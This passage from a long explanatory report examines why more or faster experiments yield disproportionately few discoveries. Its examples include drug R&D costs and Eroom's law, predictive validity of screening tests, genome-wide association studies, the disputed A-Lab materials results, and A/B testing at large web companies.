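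Developing one successful drug costs $172.7 million in cash, including trials after approval. Adding the cost of failed drugs raises this to $515.8 million. Adding the 11% a year that investors could have earned elsewhere raises it to $879.3 million, so waiting alone costs about $364 million. These figures are rough, and the 95% interval for the $879.3 million estimate is $417 million to $1.3 billion. Deloitte's *A long view of pharmaceutical R&D productivity*, which covers large companies, gives a much higher average cost from discovery to launch, rising from $1.19 billion in 2010 to $2.67 billion in 2025.

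Clinical trials have not been getting faster. The median time for clinical development was 10 years in 2025, up from 8.9 in 2024, according to the health data company IQVIA (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026). Sertkaya and colleagues, using older data and a different method, found a shorter average of 7.2 years from phase 1 to approval. IQVIA's *Accelerating Drug Development from First in Human to Approval* (2026) lists slow enrolment, long trials and gaps between trials as the main causes of delay. The gaps grew by three months in the latest report, according to the IQVIA Institute.

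Phase 2 has the highest failure rate of any stage of drug development because it is the first test of whether an effect seen in animals also appears in patients. Success rates vary by disease, with about 15.5% of drugs against infections getting from nonclinical testing to approval, compared with 4.1% of cancer drugs.

### Eroom's law

In 2012, Jack Scannell and three colleagues named the decline "Eroom's law", spelling "Moore" backwards because Moore's law describes the rapid improvement of computer chips. They found that the number of new drugs approved by the FDA per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation, had halved roughly every nine years since 1950. Over sixty years, that makes between six and seven halvings, or about a hundredfold fall.

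Meanwhile, drug discovery tools improved greatly. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) quotes figures from the 2012 paper. During the 1980s and 1990s, the number of drug-like molecules a chemist could make in a year rose perhaps 800-fold. DNA sequencing became over a billion times faster, and the cost of testing a library of compounds against a protein fell tenfold from the mid-1990s.

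The 2012 paper proposed four causes, which Lubroth, in *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*, summarises:

- Each new drug has to beat an ever-better catalogue of cheap older ones. Scannell's group called this the "better than the Beatles" problem.
- Regulators have become more cautious, especially after the thalidomide disaster led to a stricter American law in 1962.
- Companies responded to problems by adding money and staff.
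- Researchers overestimated how far molecular biology and mass testing of compounds would raise the odds that a drug works in people.

The fall in the number of drugs per billion dollars stopped around 2010 but hasn't reversed. Scannell's *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D* reports that approvals had fluctuated between 20 and 30 a year and have since roughly doubled. BioCentury's *2025 FDA approvals* (2026) counts 56 for 2025. But spending also rose, and Scannell told Lubroth that the number of drugs per billion dollars has "bumped around flat". The newer drugs also have fewer eligible patients each, partly because more of them treat rare diseases, so the number of approvals overstates the recovery.

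Amdahl's law explains part of this history. Nonclinical work takes 31 of the 117 months, so even if it took no time, development would be only about 1.4 times faster. This is why faster laboratory tests brought little benefit. But speeding up a step that isn't the bottleneck should leave productivity roughly unchanged, so something else must have got worse to cause the hundredfold decline.

### A small gain in prediction

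Scannell and Bosley think that the missing factor is predictive validity, which they judge against a later and more definitive measure, such as approval.

Suppose a researcher tests *n* drug candidates with a proxy and picks the one that scores highest. If scores follow bell curves, that candidate's expected advantage over the average is *r* times that of the truly best candidate, where *r* is the correlation between the proxy and the outcome it is meant to predict. At *r* = 0.5, the expected advantage is 1.25 standard deviations with 100 candidates and 1.62 with 1,000. With *r* at about 0.65, 100 candidates would do as well as 1,000 do at *r* = 0.5. Testing 10,000 candidates at *r* = 0.5 raises the advantage to 1.93, which a researcher could match with 1,000 candidates by raising *r* to only 0.59.

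Scannell and Bosley's result is stronger because they instead calculate what share of the compounds a company advances would go on to succeed. In one of their cases, only one compound in 100,000 is good enough. The table applies their model to that case.

| Correlation with the target | Compounds the company advances | Share of those that are good |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | top 1 in 10,000 | 0.065% |
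| 0.3 | top 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.18% |
| 0.4 | top 1 in 10,000 | 0.18% |
| 0.5 | top 1 in 10,000 | 0.45% |
| 0.5 | top 1 in 100,000 | 1.0% |
| 0.6 | top 1 in 10,000 | 1.0% |

If a test's correlation with the outcome it is meant to predict rises from 0.5 to 0.6, that helps as much as testing ten times as many compounds for each one advanced. A rise from 0.3 to 0.4 helps as much as testing a hundred times as many. When a test predicts poorly, running it faster helps very little.

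The result depends on the assumptions that good compounds are rare and that scores on the test and the target are jointly normal, with the same correlation among the very best scorers as in the middle of the range. A rare success then lies more than four standard deviations from the mean, and a weak test seldom identifies compounds that extreme. Scannell and Bosley repeated the analysis with other distributions and often, but not always, got similar results. They also say the numbers would change in late-stage trials, where many candidates are good.

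The comparison is also uncertain because nobody knows how hard it is to raise correlation by 0.1, which sounds small next to a hundredfold rise in throughput. Measuring predictive validity precisely would require giving patients many compounds, including bad ones. Scannell and Bosley concede that estimates of it will be educated guesses at best.

Adding tests is a poor substitute for having one good test. In the model, a single test with a correlation of 0.9 needs 14 candidates for each good one it finds. Three tests in a row, all correlated at 0.6 with each other and with the target, need 70 candidates for each good one and let through more bad candidates. A second test can make decisions worse if it mostly repeats the first and predicts patient outcomes poorly. A second test helps most when its errors are unrelated to those of the first.

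Scannell and Bosley also hypothesize about why predictive validity would fall over time. Where animals predicted patients' responses well, as with bacterial infections and high blood pressure, researchers found good drugs. Once those drugs became cheap generics, companies lost their reason to work on the diseases. Research moved on to diseases such as Alzheimer's, for which animal tests predict poorly. These tests stay in use because they never lead to a drug that would make them redundant. The gap in success rates between drugs for infections and drugs for cancer fits this hypothesis but doesn't test it directly, because the diseases differ in many other ways.

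Some older methods were slower but more informative. Scannell told Lubroth that chemists working on drugs to reduce stomach acid in the early 1970s tested a few compounds at a time in living animals. Each cycle was slow and expensive, but it showed potency, side effects and how the body handled the compound all at once. Later companies gave up predictive validity for speed by starting with quick tests of how tightly a compound bound to a single protein. They often produced potent compounds with other flaws that appeared only in more realistic tests, when it was too late to fix them.

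### Long trials and the choice of what to test

Trials in patients predict a drug's effects far better than tests in mice do, but they take years, and this affects which drugs companies develop. Patents last 20 years from filing, and companies usually file before trials begin. If a drug takes 7.2 years to go from phase 1 to approval, the company has just under 13 years of protected sales. If the company needs five more years to show that patients live longer, it has under eight. American law can restore lost time, but not always all of it.

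Eric Budish, Benjamin Roin and Heidi Williams looked for this effect in cancer research in their 2015 paper *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* They could not observe how long a trial would have taken for a drug that nobody developed, so they used patients' survival rates for each type and stage of cancer instead. A trial can soon show whether a drug extends life if most patients die within a year or two, but it takes much longer if most live for many years. They found fewer trials for the types and stages of cancer that patients survive longer.

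The pattern could have other explanations. Patients with advanced cancer may be more willing to join trials, and their need for new drugs is more urgent. Two further comparisons make the authors' explanation more plausible. The pattern was stronger in privately funded trials than in publicly funded ones, as expected if patents matter. It was also much weaker in blood cancers, where regulators have long accepted early markers, such as the disappearance of cancer cells from the blood and bone marrow, in place of survival.

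A surrogate endpoint is a marker that serves as a proxy test within a trial. Evidence from blood cancer suggests that a good surrogate can draw private research towards diseases that companies would otherwise neglect. Preventive drugs would benefit most, since a trial that waits for healthy people to develop cancer can use up much of the patent term.

A surrogate endpoint that accurately predicts survival among untreated patients can still fail, because a drug's effect on the marker may not predict its effect on survival. In the 1980s, doctors knew that heart attack survivors with frequent irregular heartbeats were more likely to die, so they prescribed drugs that suppressed those beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then took patients whose irregular beats the drugs had suppressed and randomly assigned them to continue the drugs or take a placebo. More than twice as many patients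 died on the drugs as on the placebo.

In 2008, the FDA approved bevacizumab for advanced breast cancer because it delayed tumour growth. Later trials found a smaller delay and no improvement in survival, and the agency withdrew the approval in 2011. The system worked as intended, since early approvals of this kind depend on later trials to confirm a benefit. But for three years, patients had taken a drug with serious side effects for a benefit that those trials did not confirm.

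A regulator's choice therefore depends on the disease. In blood cancers, remission is close to what patients want and has a long record as a marker. For a new kind of drug or a less direct marker, a quick trial may give the wrong answer.

### What the pandemic trials could speed up

The development of COVID-19 vaccines showed that much of the usual delay is avoidable. Scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020, and the FDA authorised the first vaccine that December. Earlier research on related viruses and messenger RNA vaccines had given developers a head start. Developers also overlapped trial phases that normally follow one another, and governments paid for factories and doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked.

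A company that began phase 3 alongside phase 2 could save up to 27 months, based on the averages of Sertkaya and colleagues. But about 64% of drugs fail in phase 2, so the company would waste an average of about $57 million in phase 3 spending per drug tried. Few companies would take that risk with every drug, but governments were willing to when each month of delay meant many deaths.

Other delays came from biology. The vaccine made by Pfizer and BioNTech needed two doses three weeks apart, and the researchers then had to wait for people to fall ill. Among about 43,000 volunteers, 170 developed COVID-19, 162 in the placebo group and eight in the vaccine group, an efficacy of 95%. The trial produced a result within months because the virus was spreading quickly. If infections had been ten times rarer, the researchers would have needed ten times as many volunteers or ten times as long. The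 FDA also asked for a median of two months of safety data after the last dose. No one could know in 2020 how much protection would remain after a year, and some rare side effects emerged only after millions of people had been vaccinated.

The British RECOVERY trial sped up testing in patients. It tested several treatments at once in people hospitalised with Covid-19, kept the paperwork short, and counted deaths within 28 days. Three months after the first patient joined, its organisers reported that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, cut deaths by about a third among patients on ventilators. They also found that hydroxychloroquine, which had blocked the virus in laboratory cells, did not save lives. Many doctors had already prescribed it because of the earlier laboratory result.

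The outcome came quickly because severe COVID-19 runs its course in weeks. A similar design can save time in slower diseases, though less of it. *Financing drug development via adaptive platform trials* models a trial in amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal nerve disease, that adds treatments as it runs. It assumes that a combined phase 2 and 3 takes 37 months, compared with a typical 6.7 years for the two in sequence. Testing each treatment takes about 160 patients and costs $21.2 million. Combining the phases saves time, but each patient must still be followed for six months.

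### AI-designed drugs and animal tests

Companies now use artificial intelligence to find disease mechanisms and design compounds, and the first results in patients are mixed. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites an analysis of 75 AI-discovered molecules that had entered trials since 2015. Close to 90% succeeded in phase 1, compared with 40% to 65% historically. In phase 2 about 40% succeeded, no better than before. The sample was small, and 67 of the 75 were still in trials in 2023. IQVIA (2026) reports a lower phase 1 success rate, 75%, for AI-enabled programmes at emerging companies over the latest three years, and presents it as an advantage over similar companies' other programmes.

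Phase 1 mostly tests properties of the molecule, such as whether people tolerate it, and designers have plenty of chemical data to learn from. Phase 2 tests whether acting on the chosen mechanism helps patients, where cell and animal data are weakest. The review also notes the objection that most AI-derived programmes work on well-understood biology, where safety problems were already less likely, so even the phase 1 gain may not come from the AI.

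If phase 1 success rose from 60% to 90% and nothing else changed, overall success would still rise from 8.5% to 12.7%, and a company would need about eight compounds per approval instead of 12. Further gains would require better predictions of what works in patients. Scannell, who now runs a biotechnology company, told Lubroth that training AI on poor biological models only "increases the number of wrong answers you can generate per second". He is more hopeful about companies that begin with data from human patients and then use AI to explore more possibilities.

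Regulators have begun to loosen the rules on animal tests and human trials. A 2022 American law removed the requirement to test drugs in animals before trials in people, and in April 2025 the FDA announced a plan to phase out animal tests, starting with antibody drugs. Possible replacements include computer models and "organs on chips", small devices lined with living human cells. In January 2025, the international body that harmonises drug rules revised its guideline on running trials to let companies match the amount of checking to the risk.

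The case for replacing the present tests rests on how badly they predict. *Need for NAMs* (non-animal methods) collected 60 estimates, dating back to 1963, of the failure rate of drugs entering phase 1, and only one fell between 60% and 70%. *Rewiring Drug Research and Development through Human Data-Driven Discovery (HD3)* cites a finding that only about a third of highly cited animal studies carried over into randomised trials in people. Neither figure shows that the replacements predict better. Companies will probably adopt the replacements faster if they are cheap, but adopting a cheap test with unknown predictive validity could repeat the mistake of past decades.

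Someone would have to compare the new methods with results in patients, disease by disease, and few people have a reason to pay for that. Cancer researchers told Scannell that if they built a better model and used it to find a good drug target, competitors would learn the target from the first published trial and could develop their own drugs against it without paying for the model.

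## Whether many more experiments bring proportionally more discoveries

Drug companies got fewer medicines per dollar while their laboratory tests became far cheaper, but their spending also includes clinical trials, so this decline doesn't directly show how much the extra tests contributed. Comparing the number of tests with the number of discoveries that held up is more direct. If every test had the same small chance of finding something new, ten times as many tests would bring ten times as many discoveries. Researchers in drug screening, human genetics and materials chemistry have all increased their testing enormously, with very different results.

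### Robots and chemical libraries

In high-throughput screening, robots mix thousands of compounds, each in its own small well, with a target protein and record which ones affect the protein. Combinatorial chemistry supplies the compounds by joining chemical building blocks in every possible combination. A molecule with three positions and 50 possible blocks at each has 125,000 versions.

During the 1990s and early 2000s, many large companies closed their programmes for finding drugs in natural sources such as plants and microbes. According to *A Historical Overview of Natural Products in Drug Discovery*, they believed that natural extracts kept yielding known substances, that the molecules were too complex to make and modify, and that turning an extract into a drug took too long.

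David Newman and Gordon Cragg, of the US National Cancer Institute, have periodically sorted new drugs by origin. *Dragon exploration system on marine sponge compounds interactions* reports that their survey of January 1981 to June 2006 covered 1,184 drugs, only 30% of them synthetic in origin. Newman and Cragg could identify only one drug from a combinatorial library, the cancer drug sorafenib. Their survey up to the end of 2014 raised the count to two, one of which they called a little speculative.

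This count understates the contribution of the new methods. Chemists often used combinatorial techniques to improve a compound that came from somewhere else, and several successful drugs, such as the HIV drug maraviroc, began as screening hits. Newman and Cragg also count synthetic molecules that imitate natural ones as natural in origin. And a drug approved in 2006 had usually entered development in the 1990s, before the new libraries could have contributed much. But even after a generous correction, discoveries grew far less than experiments, since the 800-fold rise in compounds per chemist brought no lasting rise in American drug approvals before about 2010.

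Antibiotics give a cleaner comparison, because one company, GlaxoSmithKline, reported its failures. *Drugs for bad bugs* (Payne et al., 2007) describes how the company screened 67 bacterial proteins between 1995 and 2001, using libraries of 260,000 to 530,000 compounds. That comes to between 17 and 36 million tests, which yielded five compounds worth developing further. The company's success rate was several times lower than in other diseases. A large part of the problem was that a compound can block a purified protein but fail to get inside a living bacterium, which none of these tests could detect.

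### Genome-wide association studies

Until the mid-2000s, geneticists studying common diseases mostly relied on candidate genes. They picked a gene that seemed relevant, such as one involved in the brain's use of serotonin, and checked whether a variant of it was more common in a few hundred patients than in healthy people. In 2002, Joel Hirschhorn and colleagues reviewed this work and found that only six of the 166 associations studied at least three times had replicated consistently. In 2019, Richard Border and colleagues tested 18 of the most popular candidate genes for depression in samples of up to 443,264 people and found them no more closely linked to depression than other genes.

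A genome-wide association study tests hundreds of thousands or millions of variants across the genome without first guessing which ones matter. A million tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce about 50,000 false positives even if no variant had any effect. Geneticists therefore require a p-value below 5 in 100 million, which is the 5% threshold divided by a million.

Small effects can pass such a strict threshold only in very large samples. If a variant explains a share *v* of the differences between people, it has about an even chance of passing in a sample of 30/*v* people. That is about 30,000 people for a variant that explains 0.1% of the differences, and about 300,000 for one that explains 0.01%.

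The findings came slowly at first and then much faster. In 2011, an international consortium studying schizophrenia started with about 9,400 patients and found seven regions of the genome linked to the disease. In 2014, with 36,989 patients, it found 108, so about four times as many patients yielded roughly 15 times as many regions. In 2022, with 76,755 patients, it found 287.

Height is the best-studied trait, because almost every medical study records it.

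| Year | People in the study | Findings | Share of height differences explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 183,727 | 180 regions | about 10% |
| 2014 | 253,288 | 697 variants | about 16% |
| 2018 | about 700,000 | 3,290 variants | about 25% |
| 2022 | 5.4 million | 12,111 variants | about 40% |

Between 2010 and 2022, the sample in genetic studies of height grew 29-fold. The number of findings grew about 40-fold, counting the 2022 variants by region. But the share of height differences that the findings explained grew only fourfold, because newly found variants had smaller effects than earlier ones. The number of findings per thousand people peaked at 4.7 in 2018 and fell to 2.3 in 2022. Loïc Yengo and colleagues concluded in the 2022 study that they had found nearly all the common variants that affect height in people of European ancestry.

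Most of these variants lie outside the parts of the genome that code for proteins, so finding out which gene a variant acts on can take years of laboratory work. Still, genetic evidence seems to be quite useful to drug developers. Eric Minikel and colleagues estimated in 2024 that drugs whose mechanism has genetic support, including evidence from rare inherited disorders, are 2.6 times as likely to get through clinical trials as those without such support.

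### The A-Lab dispute

Materials chemists use programs to calculate whether a crystal should be stable, meaning that no mixture of other compounds made from the same elements has a lower energy. In *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) note that three public databases now each list around 100,000 predicted stable compounds, far more than chemists could make by hand.

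*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes a robotic laboratory built to close this gap. The A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, took its targets from one of these databases, the Materials Project, and cross-checked them against another from Google DeepMind. Machine-learning models trained on published recipes proposed up to five ways to make each target. Robots weighed and mixed the powders, heated them in one of four furnaces, ground up the product and measured it by X-ray diffraction.

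A crystal scatters X-rays at angles that depend on how its atoms are arranged, so a powder gives a pattern of peaks. The software proposed a mixture of crystals that might explain the peaks, then calculated that mixture's pattern and adjusted it to fit the measurements, a step called Rietveld refinement. The A-Lab counted a target as made if it was more than half of the product. If no recipe achieved this, an algorithm used the results to choose new ingredients.

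The robots ran 353 experiments in 17 days, or about 21 a day. According to Chemistry World (2024), Szymanski and colleagues originally reported 41 new compounds from 58 targets, a success rate of 71%. Two more successes came after people intervened.

Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, raised objections online within days, then joined Leslie Schoop's group at Princeton to go through all 43 products. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. Of the 36 products that Szymanski and colleagues classed as full successes, 18 had very poor fits between the calculated and measured patterns. For eight, the structure used in the fit differed from the predicted one. Three were already in the standard database of known crystals.

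The most common problem, in 24 of the 36, involved disorder. The databases describe crystals in which every element has its own fixed positions, but in real crystals two similar elements often share the same positions at random. Many of the A-Lab's targets were ordered versions of disordered compounds that chemists already knew, and Leeman and colleagues found no evidence that the A-Lab had made the ordered versions.

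One target, for example, contained three magnesium atoms for every nickel atom in a regular pattern. That pattern would produce an extra peak at about 21 degrees, which the measurements lacked. Magnesium oxide and nickel oxide mix freely in any proportion, and the spacing between atoms changes steadily as nickel replaces magnesium. The spacing in the A-Lab's product corresponds to about 26% nickel, close to the 25% in an ordinary random mixture made from the same ingredients. Five other products were very likely relatives of Naples yellow, a pigment used in ancient Egypt.

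Leeman and colleagues concluded that the A-Lab had made three of its 58 targets (5%) as predicted, and that other groups had reported all three between 2021 and 2023. Leeman and colleagues acknowledge that their own fits were rough because they had to reconstruct the measurements from published graphs.

Gerbrand Ceder, one of the A-Lab's leaders, replied in December 2023 that a human could certainly analyse the samples better, but that the team had wanted to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues responded formally in 2026 in *Author Correction*. They accepted that readers had taken "new" to mean new to science, and explained that they had meant new to the prediction platform. They re-analysed the patterns by hand and confirmed 36 of the 40 reported successes, leaving four undecided. They also dropped a compound that had mistakenly been in the software's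 training data. The corrected result is 36 of 57 targets, or 63%.

The two sides no longer disagree about novelty, and part of their remaining disagreement is about definitions. Szymanski and colleagues count a target as made if the A-Lab produced either the ordered version or a partly disordered one, so a known disordered compound can be a success. They also maintain that, in all 36 cases, the measured pattern fits only if the target is in the mixture. Leeman and colleagues thought that known compounds could explain at least 40 of the 43 products. To settle this, an independent group would probably have to remake the samples and use a more precise method than powder diffraction. The original count still appears in places despite the correction. For example, *Accelerated Emergence of Self-Driving Laboratories for Accelerating Materials Discovery* credits the A-Lab with 41 new compounds.

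Di Gianluca and colleagues tested the databases again under a stricter rule that counted a prediction as a success only if the ordered structure formed and nobody had reported the compound before. They tried to make 34 predicted compounds by melting the elements together with an electric arc. Three (9%) succeeded. Ten gave disordered versions of the prediction, and many others separated into mixtures of other compounds. But a second program, which estimates the chance of disorder from the chemical formula alone, would have flagged many of the failures. None of the targets it rated more likely than not to be disordered formed the predicted structure.

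Groups of chemists that chose their targets differently have had very different success rates. Di Gianluca and colleagues describe one group that restricted its search to a single well-understood family of compounds and made 15 of the 16 it attempted. Another group tried to make 15 predicted sulfides and selenides and made none. *Human and LLM Collaboration for Accelerated Materials Synthesis and Discovery* concludes that automated synthesis has not considerably changed the rate at which chemists discover and make new materials.

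### What a self-driving laboratory accelerates

Many self-driving laboratories have an easier task than the A-Lab because they don't have to prove that anything is new. They adjust a recipe to make a known kind of material brighter, stronger or more efficient. Their throughput can be high. One platform, Rainbow, made 3,648 batches of light-emitting nanocrystals, according to *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026).

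Researchers usually report the benefit as an "acceleration factor", the number of experiments a reference strategy needs to reach a given result divided by the number the algorithm needs. Adesiji and colleagues collected 63 such benchmarks from 42 studies and found a median factor of 6. If the reference strategy needs 60 experiments to find a good enough recipe, a typical algorithm needs 10.

The acceleration factor counts experiments, so it leaves out how long each one takes and how often the robots break down. The most common reference strategy is random sampling, which few chemists would use. A comparison with an experienced chemist would be more useful, but it takes a lot of the chemist's time, and the result depends on the chemist. Most benchmarks are also retrospective, meaning that the algorithm searches a table of completed experiments. This is a fair way to compare algorithms, but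 the best answer is known to be in the table, which is rarely true of a real search.

Adesiji and colleagues found that the algorithm's advantage over random sampling, measured by the quality of the best result, peaks after 10 to 20 experiments per adjustable setting and then shrinks. For a recipe with five settings, the peak comes after 50 to 100 experiments.

### Why the returns fall short

A method can usually make only a limited number of discoveries. Suppose 100 findings are within its reach, and each test turns up one of them at random, whether or not someone has already found it. A hundred tests would find about 63 different ones, and a thousand would find nearly all of them, so ten times as many tests bring only about 1.6 times as many discoveries. In practice, some findings are also much easier to make than others, and researchers make those first. The first variants that geneticists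 linked to height had much larger effects than the ones they needed millions of people to find.

More tests average out random errors but don't remove an error that every test shares. GlaxoSmithKline could have screened ten times as many compounds against purified proteins without learning any more about whether the compounds could enter a bacterium. If two thirds of the A-Lab's products really were known disordered compounds, ten times as many targets from the same database would have produced about ten times as many known compounds.

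False positives cause a different problem, because somebody has to check the results. Suppose that one compound in 100,000 is good, and that a screen always detects it but also wrongly passes one bad compound in 1,000. A screen of 100,000 compounds gives about 100 false hits and one good one. A screen of a million gives about 1,000 false hits and ten good ones. If a laboratory can check only 100 hits a year, it will find about one good compound a year either way. The larger screen helps only if the laboratory can also check more hits or rank them so that the good ones tend to come first.

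In the A-Lab's case the robots took 17 days, and the argument about what they had made went on for more than two years.

### When more tests do pay

Genome-wide association studies escaped some of these problems because each additional person improves the measurement of every variant at once, whereas each additional compound in a screen is a separate attempt. The geneticists' main problem was noise, which larger samples reliably reduce. They found almost nothing until their samples passed a certain size, after which they found a great deal, so a laboratory that judged the method by its first few thousand patients might well have given up on it.

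The other favourable case is a heavy-tailed distribution of results, though even there the gain is usually less than proportional. The best result grows in proportion to the number of tests only when the Pareto exponent is 1. With an exponent of 2.5, as estimated from venture capital returns, ten times as many tests make the best result about 2.5 times better.

How much a search for a better material can gain depends on how far the best recipe exceeds a typical one. Adesiji and colleagues measure this by dividing the best value of a property by its median across all possible recipes. If the ratio is two, even a perfect search will at most double what a single random experiment would typically achieve. If it is a hundred, a long search may be well worth doing. However, researchers only learn the ratio by doing the search.

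### Research effort across the economy

Jones and three other economists, Nicholas Bloom, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, looked for the same pattern on a much larger scale in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They define research productivity as the rate of progress, in percentage growth per year, divided by the amount of research. They measure research by dividing spending by the wages of highly skilled workers, so that higher pay doesn't count as more research.

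The best-known case in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is computer chips. The number of transistors on a chip grew by about 35% a year from 1971 to 2014, doubling roughly every two years. Research effort rose 18-fold over the same period, so research productivity fell by a factor of 18, or nearly 7% a year. For the American economy as a whole, the paper estimates that research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s and that research productivity has fallen 41-fold. It also finds that research productivity has declined in agriculture, measured by crop yields, and in medicine, where the decline fits Eroom's law.

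Bloom and his co-authors measure progress in percentages, so going from 2,300 transistors, the number on Intel's first processor, to 4,600 counts the same as going from one billion to two billion. If they counted transistors added instead, each researcher in 2014 would have achieved thousands of times more than one in 1971. They use percentages because many theories of growth assume that a constant number of researchers produces constant percentage growth. Their results are strong evidence against that assumption, but much weaker evidence that researchers make fewer discoveries than they used to.

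For the whole economy, they measure progress by total factor productivity, output per combined unit of labour and capital. This can slow for reasons that have little to do with research, such as firms adopting good ideas more slowly. Teresa Fort and colleagues tested this objection in *Growth Is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (2025). Using records of American firms over 46 years, they found that patents per researcher had risen and that the link between patents and firms' growth had stayed fairly stable. The slowdown came from the part of growth unrelated to patents. But patents are a doubtful measure of ideas, since companies also file them to block competitors.

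The figures for research effort are uncertain too. A chip company's research budget also pays for work on speed, power use and new products, and if the share spent on such work has grown, the 18-fold rise overstates the effort spent on fitting more transistors onto a chip. But chip researchers in 2014 had much better simulators and instruments than those in 1971, so each could presumably run more tests. If so, the number of experiments needed for each doubling rose even more than the number of researchers.

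## Online experiments and continuous deployment in software

Unlike drug researchers and aircraft designers, companies that run websites can often test their ideas directly on users instead of on a stand-in. They show a change to some users, leave the page as it was for the others, and compare what the two groups do. Programmers call this an A/B test, or an online controlled experiment.

### How an A/B test works

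Suppose 5% of the visitors to a shop's website buy something, and a designer thinks a shorter order form would raise that share. The designer states this hypothesis and chooses the share of visitors who buy as the metric for testing it. Software then assigns each visitor at random to the old form or the new one. Because the assignment is random, a holiday or an advertising campaign should affect both groups equally.

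The designer also has to decide in advance how many visitors to include. Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022), in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, derive the usual rule. By convention, a result is significant if the difference between the groups exceeds 1.96 standard errors, which happens 5% of the time when the change does nothing. A real improvement passes this threshold 80% of the time if it is 2.8 standard errors in size. The standard error shrinks as the groups grow, and solving for the number of visitors in each group gives

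*n* ≈ 16σ² / δ²,

where δ is the smallest improvement the designer wants to detect and σ² is the variance of the metric. For a yes-or-no outcome with rate *p*, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*).

At a conversion rate of 5%, the variance is 0.0475. A rise to 5.25% is a relative gain of 5%, which people in the industry consider a large win. To detect it, the designer needs 16 × 0.0475 / 0.0025², or 121,600 visitors per group. A shop with 20,000 visitors a day would reach that number in just over 12 days, but would probably run the test for two full weeks because people shop differently at weekends. Detecting a gain of 1% would require 25 times as many visitors, which would take ten months. Turnaround time therefore depends mostly on the site's traffic and the size of the effect the designer wants to detect, so faster computers wouldn't shorten it.

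When the planned time is up, the designer should check that the two groups have the expected sizes before looking at sales. *Power Analysis is Essential* (Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, tested rounded corners on its donation box. The estimated effect was −15%, which seemed implausibly large. An outside statistician noticed that the new-version group's share of the data had drifted between 50% and 100% because of a bug.

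### Most ideas fail

Microsoft now runs about 100,000 A/B tests a year, according to Kohavi and Linowski's group. Its search engine, Bing, was already running more than 200 at once in 2013, according to *Online Controlled Experiments at Large Scale* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2013). The same user can take part in many tests at once, as long as the changes don't interfere with each other.

The table gives the share of tested ideas that improved the metric at several companies, which *A/B Testing Intuition Busters* collected. The last two columns give the share of statistically significant improvements that would be false alarms if tests had an 80% chance, and then a 20% chance, of detecting a real improvement.

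| Company or product | Ideas that help | False alarms, 80% chance | False alarms, 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 33% | 5.9% | 20.0% |
| Bing | 15% | 15.0% | 41.5% |
| Booking.com, Google Ads, Netflix | 10% | 22.0% | 52.9% |
| Airbnb search | 8% | 26.4% | 59.0% |

If 100 of 1,000 ideas help, tests of the usual size will detect 80 of them. About 22 of the 900 useless ideas (2.5%) will also look like improvements by chance, so about 22 of the 102 apparent successes will be false.

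Companies count successes differently, so the rates are only rough. Bing (2013) attributes its low rate to having already optimised the product. The gains from successful tests are also small, usually under 1%. Airbnb's search team ran 250 tests over 18 months and raised bookings per visitor by 6% in total. A success rate of 8% gives 20 successes, which fits the reported average gain of 0.3% each.

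These companies can test changes quickly on real users and have large budgets and skilled engineers, yet they still improve mature products by only fractions of a percent at a time. Much of the benefit of testing probably comes from the changes they decide not to release, since the people who proposed the other 230 changes at Airbnb presumably expected them to work.

### Many small tests or a few large ones

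Detecting tiny effects takes millions of users, so even Bing has to ration them. It can run large tests of a few ideas or smaller tests of many. *A/B Testing* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2018), a draft economics paper, shows that the better choice depends on the tail of the distribution of the ideas' true effects.

If the distribution of effects has a thin tail, nearly every idea has a small effect. A small test is too noisy to show whether that effect is good or bad, so the company would usually make the same decision without it. The company does better to choose a few promising ideas and test them thoroughly. If the tail is fat, a few ideas with very large effects account for most of the total value, and even a small test can identify them. The tail is fat in this sense when its Pareto exponent is below 3, and the company should then test every idea it has, even if each test is small.

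Experimenters cannot observe an idea's true effect directly, because every measured result contains noise. But Bing's tests are so large that the noise follows a bell curve whose width can be calculated for each test. Azevedo and colleagues analysed 1,466 tests, assuming that true effects follow a Student's t-distribution, which can have a fat or a thin tail. They found the centre, width and tail exponent that made the measured results most likely. Their main metric was the share of searches in which users found what they were looking for, as judged by the users' behaviour.

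The raw results already suggested a fat tail. The middle half fell within a range of 0.036%, but the best test showed a gain of about 1.5%, about 24 standard deviations above the average. The estimated tail exponent was 1.15, and with a tail that fat, a test with one million users captures about 75% of the value of a typical Bing test with 20 million. If Bing tested 20% more ideas with the same total number of users, its gains would rise by about 18%.

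Bing may already have the extra ideas. The economists report that in some areas, about 20% of the changes engineers develop never reach an A/B test because they fail an offline screening in which people rate the quality of the results. A preliminary analysis suggested that these ratings predict the online results poorly. Drug developers also reject candidates using proxy tests with low predictive validity, but Bing could cheaply run A/B tests on the changes it rejects.

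The estimate relies on a handful of extreme results, and faulty experiments produce extreme results too. Azevedo and colleagues excluded every test that showed signs of trouble, but some faulty tests may remain. They also warn against applying the result to smaller or newer products, and a "small" test with a million users is larger than most websites could run. The published version, *A/B Testing with Fat Tails* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2020), gives the same general rule.

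Their advice can be reconciled with the standard sample-size formula, though the two seem to conflict. Their rule requires a larger measured gain to release a change when the test is smaller. A company that ran many small tests and kept the usual 5% threshold would release many changes whose measured gains were false alarms.

### Start-ups that adopted testing

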